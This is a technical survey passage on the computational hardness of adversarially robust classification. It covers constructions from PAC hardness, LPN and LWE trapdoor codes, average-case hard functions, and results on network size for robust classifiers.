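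### Starting from any hard learning problem

If the hardness comes entirely from an ordinary learning problem, a pseudorandom function should not be essential. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, confirmed this by converting any hard problem in ordinary learning theory into a separation. (Much of their paper concerns simpler rules, such as conjunctions.)

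They start with a class of rules c that assign 0 or 1 to strings of n bits. The class is hard to learn in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense: no efficient algorithm can reach every desired level of accuracy for every rule in the class and every allowed distribution of inputs. To convert such a problem, they choose a number of flips k, repeat each bit of x 2k + 1 times, and add the label c(x) at the end:

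φ(x) = (2k + 1 copies of x₁, …, 2k + 1 copies of x_n, c(x)).

The new rule takes a majority vote in each block and applies c to the result. It is robust at radius k because it ignores the last bit and k flips cannot change any majority. It is also efficient if c is. A non-robust learner can output the last bit.

The hardness proof shows that an efficient robust learner for the new task would give an efficient PAC learner for the original problem, which is assumed not to exist. The PAC learner converts each labelled example (x, c(x)) into φ(x), which is possible because the label is known, and runs the robust learner on the results to obtain a classifier h. To classify a new x whose label is unknown, it repeats the bits of x as before, appends a random bit, and applies h. The resulting input is either φ(x) or one bit flip away from it, so h is right whenever it is robust at φ(x).

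The proof works for both the fixed-label and the true-label definitions of robustness, because the new rule gives the same answer throughout the ball around each sample. With unlimited computing time, the number of examples needed grows linearly with the logarithm of the number of rules, as with other finite lists. It does not depend on k, because a learner can undo the repetition first.

In a concrete example based on RSA, the input is an encrypted number y, and the label is 1 if the original number, the cube root of y modulo N, is odd. In the earlier example with N = 55, 13 decrypts to 7, so the label is 1. In six-bit binary, 13 is 001101, and for k = 2 the sample consists of five copies of each of these bits, followed by a single 1. Someone with the secret exponent can recover 13 by majority vote and decrypt it. For large N, the standard assumption about RSA implies that nobody without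 the secret can efficiently predict the label noticeably better than by guessing. Anyone can produce new examples by cubing numbers, so this task is more like the encoded trapdoor generator than the pseudorandom function.

With repetition, the adversary may flip at most about 1/(2n) of the bits, however large k is. Gourdeau and colleagues remark that better codes help. With BCH codes, the encoded string is about n + k log n bits long. For n = 1,000 and k = 50, that is roughly 1,500 bits, compared with 101,001 for repetition, so the tolerated share rises from 0.05% to about 3%. The code in the pseudorandom-function task would raise it to about an eighth.

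The table compares the three constructions.

| Construction | Assumption | Share of flipped bits tolerated | What no efficient learner can do robustly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor generator with a code | quadratic residuosity | a constant | noticeably beat chance for every N |
| Pseudorandom function with a code | one-way functions exist | about 1/8 | noticeably beat chance for a random key |
| Conversion with repetition | some PAC problem is hard | about 1/(2n) | reach every level of accuracy on every task |

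The conversion needs the weakest assumption, that hard PAC problems exist. One-way functions imply this, but Gourdeau and colleagues report that researchers do not expect the converse to hold. The conversion's conclusion is also weaker. A PAC problem can be hard because each efficient learner fails on some rule and distribution, possibly a different one for each learner, and failure may only mean an error rate stuck at 1% when the goal was 0.1%. With the pseudorandom function, choosing the key at random gives a task on which no efficient learner does noticeably better than a coin flip.

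The conversion preserves the stronger kind of hardness if the original problem has it. Applied to F_k, it gives almost the same task as that of Degwekar and colleagues, except that F_k(x) is the class and not part of the encoded message. The conversion also preserves hardness for learners that can query the label of any string they choose, because a learner can answer a query about the converted task by taking the majority votes and making one query about the original problem. Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn even with such queries, so the robust version is too.

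In all three constructions, the adversary first changes the giveaway bit, and nothing in the sample shows that it has changed. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) instead takes a task that is hard to learn robustly and adds short cryptographic signatures, protected by an error-correcting code, so that a classifier can detect tampering. An adversary with unlimited computing power can forge a signature, but an efficient one cannot. The resulting problem has a classifier that withstands efficient adversaries even when they can change a number of bits proportional to the input length.

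## Tasks built from noisy codes and lattices

Every separation described so far relies on a giveaway coordinate to make ordinary learning easy. Degwekar and colleagues also constructed two tasks that don't need one. The unaltered samples satisfy simple linear equations that a learner can work out quickly. Adding a little random noise turns classification into a standard hard problem from cryptography. This problem is learning parity with noise (LPN) for bit strings and learning with errors (LWE) for lists of whole numbers modulo q.

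### Codewords and flipped codewords

A linear code is a set of bit strings, called codewords, that satisfy a fixed list of parity checks. Each check requires an even number of ones among certain positions. If each row of a matrix H has ones at the positions in one check and zeros elsewhere, the codewords are the strings y with Hy = 0 modulo 2. Adding two codewords bit by bit modulo 2 gives another codeword.

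The LPN task uses strings of length m = 8n and a matrix H with 2n rows:

class 0: a random codeword y; class 1: a random codeword with every bit flipped.

Flipping every bit changes the parity of a check exactly when the check has an odd number of positions. A check of odd size is therefore even on class 0 and odd on class 1, so one such check is enough to classify all unaltered samples correctly.

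The learner does not know H, but it can recover the checks by Gaussian elimination. The code has 2^(6n) codewords, and about 6n + 20 random ones generate all the others by addition, except with probability about one in a million. The learner solves for the checks that all these samples satisfy and picks one with an odd number of positions.

The learner can also produce new data of either class, which is impossible in the pseudorandom-function task. Adding up a random selection of class 0 samples gives a fresh random codeword, and flipping all its bits gives a fresh sample of class 1. The learner can also compute the exact probability of any string under either class. For class 0, this is 2^(−6n) if the string passes every check and 0 otherwise. The learner therefore has a complete description of both distributions, so more samples would give it no new information.

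Classifying the unaltered samples is easy only outside the SQ model, because it relies on Gaussian elimination, which needs individual examples. An SQ learner could not do even this half of the task, for essentially the same reason it cannot learn parities.

### What a little noise does

The check that the learner finds typically involves about half of all positions. Flipping any one of those bits reverses its answer.

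The adversary that Degwekar and colleagues use picks t positions at random and flips them, where t is about √n/3. It does not need to know the check or look at the sample. For n = 3,600, it flips 19 bits in a string of 28,800. About half the time, an odd number of these flips lands on positions in the check, so the learner's classifier does no better than random guessing.

The LPN assumption implies that no other efficient method does noticeably better. Given a random code, it holds that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a codeword with this much noise from a completely random string. A random string remains random when every bit is flipped, so

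noisy codeword ≈ random string = flipped random string ≈ noisy flipped codeword,

where ≈ means computationally indistinguishable. The two classes of altered samples therefore look alike to every efficient learner.

This meets the stronger definition of hardness and also rules out adversarial training, in which a learner alters its training samples and learns from the results. In the proof, the learner has H itself, so it can make as many noisy, correctly labelled samples as it has time for, but these samples do not help.

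### Hiding sparse checks in the code

For a truly random code, nobody knows an efficient classifier that withstands this noise. Degwekar and colleagues therefore choose H so that it looks random but contains a trapdoor, a set of checks that each involve only a few positions. They build it as follows:

1. Draw a random n × 8n matrix A and a random n × n matrix S, both with entries 0 and 1.
2. Draw an n × 8n matrix E in which every row has exactly t ones in random positions, with t odd.
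3. Compute SA + E modulo 2, and let H consist of the rows of A followed by the rows of SA + E.

Each row in the lower half of H is a random sum of rows of A plus a sparse row of E, so it is also a noisy codeword, from the code generated by the rows of A. Under the LPN assumption, it cannot be efficiently distinguished from a random string. The same holds for all n rows together, which can be shown by replacing them with random strings one at a time. If an efficient program could distinguish H from a random matrix with advantage α, at least one of these n replacements would change its probability of accepting by at least α/n, and the program would break LPN.

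Every row of E is nevertheless a valid check. Subtracting SA from the lower half of H leaves E, so each row of E is a sum of rows of H, and Ey = 0 for every codeword y. For n = 3,600, the learner can generate any of the 2^7200 valid checks, including the rows of E, but it lacks an efficient way to find those rows.

The hardness proof for the task uses the LPN assumption twice, first to replace H with a truly random matrix without noticeably changing any efficient learner's success, and then to apply the argument about noisy codewords to the random code.

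Degwekar and colleagues note that this is also the security proof of a public-key encryption scheme that Michael Alekhnovich published in 2003. In encryption terms, H is the public key, E is the private key, and the class is the secret bit. Adding noise encrypts the bit, and the robust classifier decrypts it.

### A majority vote over the sparse checks

A small example shows why sparse checks help. Suppose a code has nine-bit strings and three parity checks, one for each block of three bits. The string 011 101 000 is a codeword because every block has an even number of ones. Flipping all its bits gives 100 010 111, in which every block has an odd number. The sum of the three checks, the parity of all nine bits, is also a valid check, but flipping any single bit reverses it. A single flip does not change the result of a majority vote over the three blocks, because it changes the parity of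 only one block.

The robust classifier does the same with the n rows of E. It computes every check on the input and answers 1 if more than half are odd and 0 otherwise. On unaltered samples, no check is odd for class 0, and every check is odd for class 1 because each check covers an odd number t of positions.

A flipped bit affects only the checks that include its position. With overwhelming probability, no position belongs to more than t checks, so ε flips change at most tε checks. The vote is correct as long as tε is below n/2. Degwekar and colleagues choose t = 2⌊√n/6⌋ − 1 and ε = ⌊√n⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so tε is at most n/3.

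For n = 3,600, this gives t = 19 and a radius of 60 flips. The classifier computes 3,600 checks and compares the number that are odd with 1,800.

| Change to the sample | Odd checks, class 0 | Odd checks, class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,600 |
| 19 random flips | about 45 | about 3,555 |
| Any 60 flips | at most 1,140 | at least 2,460 |

A position belongs to 2.4 checks on average. The chance that any of the 28,800 positions belongs to more than 19 checks is about 4 in 100 million, so the bounds in the last row are reliable.

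*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification* sets the threshold at n instead of n/2, and its proof gives a lower bound of 2n − n/3 odd checks for class 1. Both figures would be right if E had 2n rows, but E has n, so at most n checks can be odd and the printed rule would answer 0 on every input. The rest of the proof holds with n/2 as the threshold.

These numbers illustrate the classifier, but the task becomes hard only for much larger n. When rows have only 19 ones, a learner could find E by repeating Gaussian elimination on random sets of positions, since each run would reveal about 100 of the 3,600 rows.

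### The same construction with whole numbers

In the LWE task, a sample is a list of m whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, with all arithmetic modulo q. The size of a perturbation is the largest change to any entry, counting q − 1 and 0 as neighbours. Let A be an n × m matrix and s a random list of n numbers modulo q. The two classes are

class 0: sᵀA; class 1: sᵀA + (q/2, …, q/2).

Degwekar and colleagues set q = n³ and m = n·log₂q + 2n. For simplicity, we assume q is even. The lists in class 0, repeated with period q in every direction, form a lattice, which is a regular grid of points. Class 1 is the same grid shifted by q/2 in every coordinate. Gaussian elimination again separates unaltered samples and lets a learner generate new ones.

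The adversary adds to each entry a small random whole number drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation q/n². The LWE assumption is that the result looks like a list of completely random numbers. Adding q/2 to every entry of a random list leaves it random, so the two noisy classes are indistinguishable, by the same argument as before.

Here the trapdoor is a list c of zeros and ones with Ac = 0 modulo q. It selects entries of a sample, and these entries always add up to 0 if the sample is an unaltered one of class 0. Degwekar and colleagues use an algorithm by Gentry, Peikert and Vaikuntanathan (2008) that samples A together with a matrix T of such lists.

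One such list is enough to classify, and it can be planted by drawing every column of A except the last at random, choosing a random subset of these columns, and setting the last column to minus the subset's sum. There are 2^(m−1) subsets but only q^n possible columns, fewer by a factor of 2^(2n−1), so the last column is almost exactly as random as the others. Even an algorithm with unlimited computing time could barely distinguish this matrix from a random one. In the LPN task, by contrast, only efficient algorithms fail to distinguish the matrix H from a random one.

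For a small example, let q = 16, n = 1 and m = 4. Suppose the first three columns drawn are 3, 5 and 7, and the chosen subset contains 3 and 5. The last column is then −8, which equals 8 modulo 16, so A = (3, 5, 7, 8) and c = (1, 1, 0, 1). With s = 5, the class 0 sample is (15, 9, 3, 8). Its selected entries add up to 32, which is 0 modulo 16. Adding q/2 = 8 to every entry gives the class 1 sample (7, 1, 11, 0), whose selected entries add up to 8. If an adversary changes each entry by at most 1, the sum moves by at most 3, so it stays closer to 0 for class 0 and to 8 for class 1.

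If no entry changes by more than q/(4m), the sum of the selected entries changes by at most q/4. A random c selects about half the entries, so the sum usually changes by at most about q/8, which is well within what the classifier can tolerate.

This works only if c has an odd number of ones. With an even number, the shifts of q/2 add up to a multiple of q, so the sum is 0 for both classes. Degwekar and colleagues do not state this condition, but it is easy to meet. To plant a single list, one can choose a subset with an even number of columns, and the last column then makes the total odd. With a whole matrix T, one odd column is enough, because their classifier outputs 1 if any sum lies more than q/4 from 0.

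The proof also requires the adversary's noise to stay within the radius q/4m. The stated assumption cuts the noise off only at q/2n, which is larger, so a few entries could change by too much. For n = 1,000, q is a billion and m is about 31,900. The radius is then about 7,800, the standard deviation is 1,000, and the cut-off is 500,000. An entry would have to change by almost eight standard deviations to exceed the radius. The chance that any of the 31,900 entries does so is below one in a billion, and it shrinks quickly as n grows. Cutting the noise off at the radius therefore repairs the proof while barely changing the noise distribution. But for n = 100, the radius is only slightly more than one standard deviation, so the argument works only for fairly large n.

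The simple way of planting a check would not work for bit strings. The list c selects about half of all entries, which is harmless when each error is tiny compared with q, because the sum of the errors stays small. Modulo 2, however, no nonzero error is small. A check on half the positions is the same fragile kind that the learner already has, so the rows of E must be sparse.

### The efficient classifier tolerates less than the best one

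A classifier with unlimited computing time could search all codewords and flipped codewords for the one nearest to the input. It would tolerate flips up to almost half the smallest distance between the two classes. Degwekar and colleagues put this tolerance at 0.1m flips, compared with order √m for the classifier that uses E.

The figure of 0.1m fits the code in their overview, which has 2^n codewords of length 8n. The code in their formal theorem has 2^(6n) codewords, which lie closer together. For that code, a standard count of how many strings lie near a codeword gives a radius of about 0.02m. For n = 3,600, that is roughly 600 flips, ten times the 60 that the efficient classifier tolerates. For n = 360,000, where the string has 2.88 million bits, the radius is about 60,000 flips, and the efficient classifier tolerates about 600. The ratio between the two radii grows in proportion to √m.

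In the LWE task, the efficient radius is q/4m, while a search through the lattice could tolerate a constant fraction of q, about one eighth by a similar count. For n = 1,000, this is more than 16,000 times the efficient radius.

Degwekar and colleagues do not find the gap surprising, because random codes are harder to decode than codes designed for decoding. Their pseudorandom-function task uses a designed code and tolerates m/8 flips, or 3,600 in a string of 28,800 bits. The LPN task cannot use the same remedy. If its samples were encoded with a good error-correcting code, the learner could also run the public decoder, remove the noise, apply Gaussian elimination and obtain a robust classifier.

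A sparser E would increase the efficient radius, since the vote works as long as tε < n/2. With rows of weight about n^0.3, the vote would tolerate about n^0.7/2 flips instead of √n. But sparser rows are easier to find, so this would require assuming that LPN remains hard with less noise. Degwekar and colleagues note that LPN is easy once the noise rate falls below about log n/n.

Encryption schemes face the same constraint. *On Public Key Encryption from Noisy Codewords* (2015) considers Alekhnovich's scheme and two based on LWE, one by Regev and one by Gentry, Peikert and Vaikuntanathan. Such schemes either use numbers modulo q, where q grows with the desired security, or work with bits but allow only sparse noise, which makes them easier to attack. Cryptographers conjecture that no usable trapdoor exists when noise affects a constant fraction of the bits. If they are right, the task has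 no efficient robust classifier in that case.

### In what sense the task is more natural

Degwekar and colleagues consider the noisy-code tasks more natural than the one built from a pseudorandom function, though they acknowledge that this is subjective. Their reason is that people studied the problem of telling noisy codewords from random strings long before anyone asked about robust classifiers, and that it arises in other settings, such as the encryption schemes above.

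The task also avoids an objection to the earlier constructions, in which the label is part of the input. The learner already knows both distributions completely, so the perturbation alone makes classification hard. However, this requires a stronger assumption. One-way functions could exist even if LPN and LWE turned out to be easy, in which case the pseudorandom-function task would remain hard but these two would not.

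The LPN task only partly resembles image classification. Networks that recognise photographs usually cope with a little random noise and fail on carefully chosen changes, whereas every efficient learner fails on the LPN task when well under 1% of the positions are flipped at random. Gradient descent, the usual way of training such networks, could not learn even the unaltered LPN task if it relied on averages over many examples, as an SQ learner does.

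## Tasks where every robust classifier is too expensive to compute

The pseudorandom-function and noisy-code tasks have efficient robust classifiers, and the only difficulty is finding them. In other tasks, a robust classifier may exist as a mathematical function, but no efficient program computes it. Better training methods or a complete description of both classes would not help in that case, because an efficient learner can only output an efficient program.

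Degwekar and colleagues cover this case by slightly changing their definition of a hard task. The procedure for altering samples must defeat every program of polynomial size, whether or not a learner could find that program. The program may contain any facts about the task that fit into polynomially many bits, even facts that are infeasible to compute. The pseudorandom-function task does not meet this definition, because for every key k there is a small robust program with k written into it.

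### Random strings and generator outputs

The simplest example comes from Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, who used it to introduce their trapdoor task. It needs only an ordinary pseudorandom generator G that stretches n/2 bits to n. Class 0 consists of random n-bit strings, and class 1 consists of the outputs G(s) for random seeds s. G is public, so the family contains a single pair of distributions and a learner needs no data.

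A count like the one for the trapdoor generator shows that a robust classifier exists. Let n = 1,000. Then G has at most 2^500 outputs. Fewer than 2^465 strings lie within 100 flips of any one output, so fewer than 2^965 of the 2^1000 strings lie that close to some output. A random string therefore differs from every output in more than 100 places, except with probability below 2^(−35), or about one in 34 billion. The rule "answer 1 if the input is within 50 flips of some output, and 0 otherwise" is then correct on nearly every sample after any 50 flips. By the same count, the rule still works for longer strings when about 5.5% of the bits change, or close to a quarter if the generator has a much shorter seed.

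Evaluating the rule by brute force means trying 2^500 seeds, and no efficient program can replace it. A program that is right with probability 1/2 + α would answer 1 more often on generator outputs than on random strings, by a margin of 2α, and would therefore break the generator. Since the program may contain facts about G, the generator must be secure against all programs of polynomial size, which is a somewhat stronger assumption than security against polynomial-time algorithms. Storing outputs in the program helps little, because a program containing a billion of them would recognise a fresh class 1 sample with probability about 10^9/2^500.

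As described so far, this task is hard even without an adversary. Adding a giveaway bit, as in the earlier tasks, makes unaltered samples easy to classify.

### A function that no small program predicts

The generator task depends on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, avoided such assumptions by starting from a function g that is average-case hard. This means that g assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits, and every program below a certain size and running time gets nearly half of these values wrong. Degwekar and colleagues, who include Nakkiran, combined g with an error-correcting code:

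class 0: (0, Encode(x, g(x))); class 1: (1, Encode(x, 1 − g(x))).

This is the pseudorandom-function task with g in place of F_k, and the earlier arguments carry over. With unlimited time, one can still classify correctly when an eighth of the bits are flipped, but any efficient classifier that beats chance on the altered samples would yield an efficient program that predicts g equally well. The main difference is that g has no key, so there is nothing short that can be added to a program to make g easy to compute, as k does for F_k.

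A counting argument proves that such functions exist. If we fix a program and then choose g by tossing a coin for each input, the program will agree with g on about half of the inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it agrees on more than a fraction 1/2 + α of them is at most e^(−2α²·2^n). For n = 100 and α = 10^(−6), this is about 2^(−3.7 × 10^18). There are only about 2^(10^18) programs up to 10^18 bits (125 million gigabytes) long. Therefore, for almost every choice of g, none of these programs agrees with g on more than a fraction 1/2 + α of the inputs.

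This argument does not settle whether P equals NP, because it does not identify a particular hard function. A function chosen by coin tosses has no description much shorter than the table of its 2^n values, so at n = 100 the robust classifier is impossible to write down, not only slow to run. One can avoid this by listing all possible tables in alphabetical order and letting g be the first that is hard for every program below a given size and running time. A short program can then serve as the robust classifier by following this definition to compute g, but it has to search through an astronomical number of tables.

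### Weaker programs and less conspicuous giveaways

Nakkiran considers a function of this kind unlikely to appear in nature. The construction also works with much easier functions, as long as g is hard for the class of programs being considered. No classifier in that class can then be robust, provided the class allows the small amount of extra computation needed to prepare the classifier's input. In Nakkiran's version, if g is hard for programs with running time s(n), then no program whose running time is shorter than s(n) by a suitable multiple of n can be robust.

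Parity is a standard example. Small circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot predict the parity of a long random string noticeably better than guessing, although an ordinary program computes it in one pass. If g is parity and the code repeats each bit, which these circuits can do, then the task has an efficient robust classifier, but none of these circuits is one. Nakkiran suggests choosing g to be hard for neural networks of a particular size, which would make robustness depend on network size.

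Nakkiran also removed the conspicuous giveaway coordinate. Picture the numbers from 0 to 1 as a circle, with 0 and 1 at the same point. For a random string z of n bits, the input consists of 2n pairs of points on this circle:

- n pairs of the form (a, a + 2ε·g(z)), each with its own random a;
- n pairs of the form (b, b + z_i/2), one for each bit z_i, each with its own random b.

The class is g(z). Each coordinate alone is uniformly random, so it reveals nothing about the class. But the two points of each a-pair coincide for class 0 and are 2ε apart for class 1, which makes ordinary classification easy. An adversary who can move every coordinate by ε can push the points of each a-pair together and erase this signal. The b-pairs still reveal z if ε is below 1/8, because their points start either 0 or 1/2 apart and the adversary can change this gap by at most 2ε < 1/4. A robust classifier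 can therefore recover z, but it must then compute g(z) to find the class.

Random noise does much less damage than the adversary. Suppose each coordinate moves by a random amount of up to ε, and a simple classifier outputs 1 if any a-pair is at least 2ε apart. For class 0, the gap stays below 2ε with probability 1. For class 1, each gap is equally likely to grow or shrink, and the classifier fails only if all n gaps shrink. With 20 pairs, this has a probability of about one in a million. In this respect the task is more like image recognition than the LPN task is.

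### Samples that are cheap to draw

Drawing a sample from either class requires the value g(x), which no efficient program can compute, so generating training data would take either enormous computing power or a stored table of values. If an efficient physical process produces the data in a real task, an arbitrary average-case hard function is a poor model of that task.

Degwekar and colleagues solve this problem with a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that maps the n-bit strings onto themselves without repeats. They also use a hard-core bit of f. This is a bit b(x) that is easy to compute from x, but that no efficient program can predict from f(x) noticeably better than by guessing. The classes become

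class 0: (0, Encode(f(x), b(x))); class 1: (1, Encode(f(x), 1 − b(x))).

To draw a sample, one picks x and then computes f(x) and b(x), both of which are easy. The classifier receives only f(x) and has to work out b(x) from it. With unlimited time, it can try all 2^n strings until it finds x. Because f maps no two strings to the same value, f(x) determines x and therefore the right bit.

Raising a number to a power modulo a prime is a common candidate for f. With the prime 11, the map from x to 2^x modulo 11 rearranges the numbers from 1 to 10. Let b(x) be 1 if x is greater than 5 and 0 otherwise. Someone who picks x = 8 computes 2^8 = 256, which is 3 modulo 11, and knows that b(8) = 1. The class 0 sample encodes (3, 1) and the class 1 sample encodes (3, 0). To tell them apart, a classifier that decodes the number 3 must work out whether the exponent was in the upper or lower half of its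 range. Nobody knows how to do this efficiently for primes of many hundreds of digits.

Squaring modulo N = pq, which the trapdoor generator uses, would not work here because for any fixed N, a small program can contain p and q and use them to compute square roots quickly. So the permutation must have no trapdoor.

The generator task with a giveaway bit can also be sampled efficiently, and it needs only a pseudorandom generator, which can be built from any one-way function. The permutation is therefore convenient but not necessary. Both tasks avoid computing g, but they rely on a cryptographic assumption in its stronger form, which must hold against all programs of polynomial size.

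### Random codes at constant noise

The noisy-code task can also be changed so that it has no efficient robust classifier, again without a giveaway bit. Degwekar and colleagues use a truly random linear code with 2^n codewords of length m = 8n and no planted sparse checks. The classes are again codewords and flipped codewords, and unaltered samples are as easy to classify as before. The adversary now flips a constant fraction of the bits at random, instead of on the order of √n bits.

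The ordinary LPN assumption is too weak to rule out an efficient robust classifier. It covers only programs that have no precomputed information about the code, whereas a robust classifier could contain facts about the code that took exponential time to find. Degwekar and colleagues therefore assume that LPN is hard with preprocessing. Under this assumption, no efficient program can distinguish a noisy codeword from a random string, even with a polynomial-length hint computed from the code in unlimited time.

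In the proof, the preprocessing algorithm searches all classifiers of a given polynomial size and writes down the best one as its hint. By assumption, this classifier cannot distinguish noisy codewords from random strings, so it cannot distinguish the two noisy classes either, as in the previous section. The assumption is close to the conclusion, so most of the evidence for the result has to come from what is known about decoding.

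The formal theorem of Degwekar and colleagues allows 2n flips, a quarter of the string's length m, which is too many for any robust classifier to exist, however long it may run. By the standard count for random codes, the closest codewords and flipped codewords differ in about 0.295m places, so every sample of one class has a sample of the other at about that distance. At any radius above half that distance, about 0.147m, some string lies within reach of both. The paper's overview uses 0.1m, which is below this limit, and the proof works unchanged there because the assumption covers noise at any constant rate. For n = 1,000, the string has 8,000 bits and the limit is about 1,180 flips, while the theorem allows 2,000 and the overview allows 800.

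A short hint seems unlikely to help at this noise level because even sparse checks give too weak a signal. If noise flips each bit with probability η, the probability that a check on d positions has even parity exceeds the probability that it has odd parity by (1 − 2η)^d. In a typical code with n = 1,000 and m = 8,000, even the sparsest check covers about 137 positions. At η = 0.1, the difference is 0.8^137, or about 5 × 10^(−14). To detect a bias this small, a classifier would have to combine roughly 10^26 checks, and this number grows exponentially with n.

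Hints of this kind help when there is less noise. *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* (Bogdanov, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) uses a random collection of sparse checks as the hint. The algorithm counts how many checks are odd, flips each bit of the input in turn, and treats a bit as an error if flipping it lowers the count. It works in polynomial time up to a noise rate of order (log n)²/n, compared with log n/n for the best known polynomial-time method without a hint. It requires codes in which every nonzero codeword is very nearly half ones, which is true of most codes whose length is a sufficiently high power of n. Such codes have checks on about n/log n positions, so the margin at this noise rate is only polynomially small. At n = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, a noise rate of (log n)²/n is 0.04%, far below the 10% in the classification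 task.

Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that for most of these codes, no polynomial-size collection of checks can go beyond (log n)²/n if the algorithm decides by comparing the number of odd checks with a threshold. Using a fixed number of thresholds instead of one does not help. This is evidence for the assumption, but it covers only one kind of algorithm. They note that current complexity theory cannot even rule out that a two-layer version, which takes thresholds of such thresholds, decodes every code. Decoding with preprocessing is NP-hard in the worst case, even approximately, but that result applies to specially constructed codes and inputs, not random ones.

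The LWE task changes in the same way. The noise in each entry now has a standard deviation of q/100 instead of q/n², and is cut off at q/10. A count like the earlier one shows that searching the whole lattice still works when every entry changes by up to about q/8, so a robust classifier exists at radius q/10. The trapdoor from the previous section no longer helps. For n = 1,000, it adds up about 16,000 entries, and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 1.3q. The sum therefore wraps around the whole range of q values and is almost uniformly random for both classes. Degwekar and colleagues assume that no other hint of polynomial length works better than the trapdoor.

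## Whether robust neural networks must be larger than accurate ones

In the tasks of the previous section, no efficient program is robust. A milder possibility is that efficient robust classifiers exist but require larger networks than accurate ones do. Researchers might then have failed to train robust networks partly because the networks they tried were too small. This hypothesis concerns only whether such classifiers exist at a given size, and Nakkiran distinguishes it from two hypotheses about learning: that learning a robust classifier takes more data, and that it takes more computation.

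### A task where every linear rule is fragile

Nakkiran's first example has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and inputs with n coordinates. Each coordinate independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. The simple classifiers are the linear ones, which output the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. The adversary may change every coordinate by up to ε = 1/2.

Let n = 40,000. For class +1, the plain sum of the coordinates has a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is wrong for about 3 samples in 100,000. Moving every coordinate by a random amount of up to 1/2 raises the standard deviation only to 208 and the error rate to about 6 in 100,000. Under the same limit, an adversary can push all the coordinates in the same direction and shift the sum by 20,000. Even a change of 0.03 per coordinate shifts the sum by 1,200, which makes the sign wrong for about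 98% of samples.

Other weights do not help. Let ‖w‖₁ be the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The adversary can lower y⟨w, x⟩ by ‖w‖₁/2, but the average of y⟨w, x⟩ is at most 0.02‖w‖₁. The rule therefore classifies correctly under attack only when y⟨w, x⟩ exceeds its average by at least 0.48‖w‖₁. By Hoeffding's inequality, this happens with probability at most e^(−0.48²/2), or about 89%, so every linear rule has a robust loss of at least about 11%. The table shows that rules that give equal weight to k coordinates have a robust loss well above this bound.

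| Classifier | Ordinary error | Error under attack, ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | 49% | 49% |
| Sum of 101 coordinates | 42% | all but about one sample in a million |
| Sum of 40,000 coordinates | 0.003% | essentially 100% |
| Sum of 40,000 coordinates after rounding | 0.003% | 0.003% |

The last classifier uses the nonlinear rounding step from the binary model of Schmidt and colleagues. In that model, linear learners could also become robust with more examples. Here the perturbation is larger than the average signal in a coordinate, so no amount of data makes a linear rule robust.

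(Nakkiran gives the average of y·x_i as 0.01 and states the theorem for every ε between 0.01 and 1. The average is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so the range should start there. For ε between 0.01 and 0.02, the plain sum is robust when n is large.)

### A trade-off that comes from the classifiers

Networks trained to be robust are usually less accurate on unaltered inputs. Tsipras and colleagues had attributed this to the task itself, and constructed data for which a good ordinary classifier exists but a good robust one does not. Nakkiran rejects this explanation for images, because people seem to classify them robustly, and proposes that the trade-off comes from the kind of classifier being used.

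The first example has such a trade-off. A linear rule that uses more coordinates is more accurate, but it also gives the adversary more coordinates to push. For rules with weights 0 and 1, Nakkiran proves that

(robust loss) + (ordinary loss)^γ ≥ 1,

where γ depends only on ε. The proof compares two rates. Under attack, the accuracy of a rule with k coordinates falls exponentially in k, while its ordinary error cannot be smaller than 0.49^k. At ε = 1/2, this gives γ ≈ 0.16, so a rule with an ordinary error of 10^(−10) can be right on at most 2.4% of samples under attack. The trade-off disappears once the classifier may round its inputs.

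Rounding makes the classifier only slightly more complex, and it works because the unaltered coordinates take just two values. In Nakkiran's second example, which is built from the average-case hard functions of the previous section, the gap in complexity is exponential. Neither example shows that such a gap exists for photographs.

### Exponential size for linearly separable data

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, looked for a size gap in data with more realistic properties. They required the two classes to be well separated, as earlier measurements had found for real image collections, and also linearly separable, so that ordinary classification is easy. They then asked how large a ReLU network must be to classify such data robustly. (A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative values by 0.)

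The hard data lie near a grid. The first d − 1 coordinates each take K evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, where K is about 1/(2ε). An arbitrary table assigns +1 or −1 to each of the K^(d−1) grid points. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 where the table has +1 and slightly below where it has −1.

A linear rule can classify these points by the last coordinate, which reveals the label, as in the construction by Bubeck and colleagues. The grid points are at least 2ε apart, so a robust classifier exists at any radius below ε. But an adversary can set the last coordinate to 1/2, so a robust classifier must reproduce the table from the other coordinates.

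The grid has K^(d−1) points, so there are 2^(K^(d−1)) possible tables. For K = 5 and d = 3, that is 25 points and about 34 million tables. If networks of a given size could handle every table, they could label the grid points in every possible way, so their VC dimension would be at least K^(d−1). Allowing errors on a tenth of the points only lowers this bound to about 0.05K^(d−1). The VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most polynomial in its number of parameters, so the number of parameters must grow exponentially with d.

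The theorem shows that for some tables, every ReLU network with fewer than about (2ε)^(−(d−1)/6) parameters has a robust error above a fixed constant. With ε = 0.1 and constant factors set to 1, this threshold is 3,125 parameters at d = 31 and about 10^91 at d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. The result holds for uniform data on the grid and for any distribution that gives no region far too little weight. It also holds for other kinds of model whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters.

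Fitting a training set robustly takes far fewer parameters than classifying new examples robustly. For N examples from well-separated classes, Li and colleagues construct a network with about Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, that is correct throughout the ball around every training example. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images, Nd is about 47 million. They conjecture that this difference in size explains why adversarial training can reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images of CIFAR-10 but does much worse on new images.

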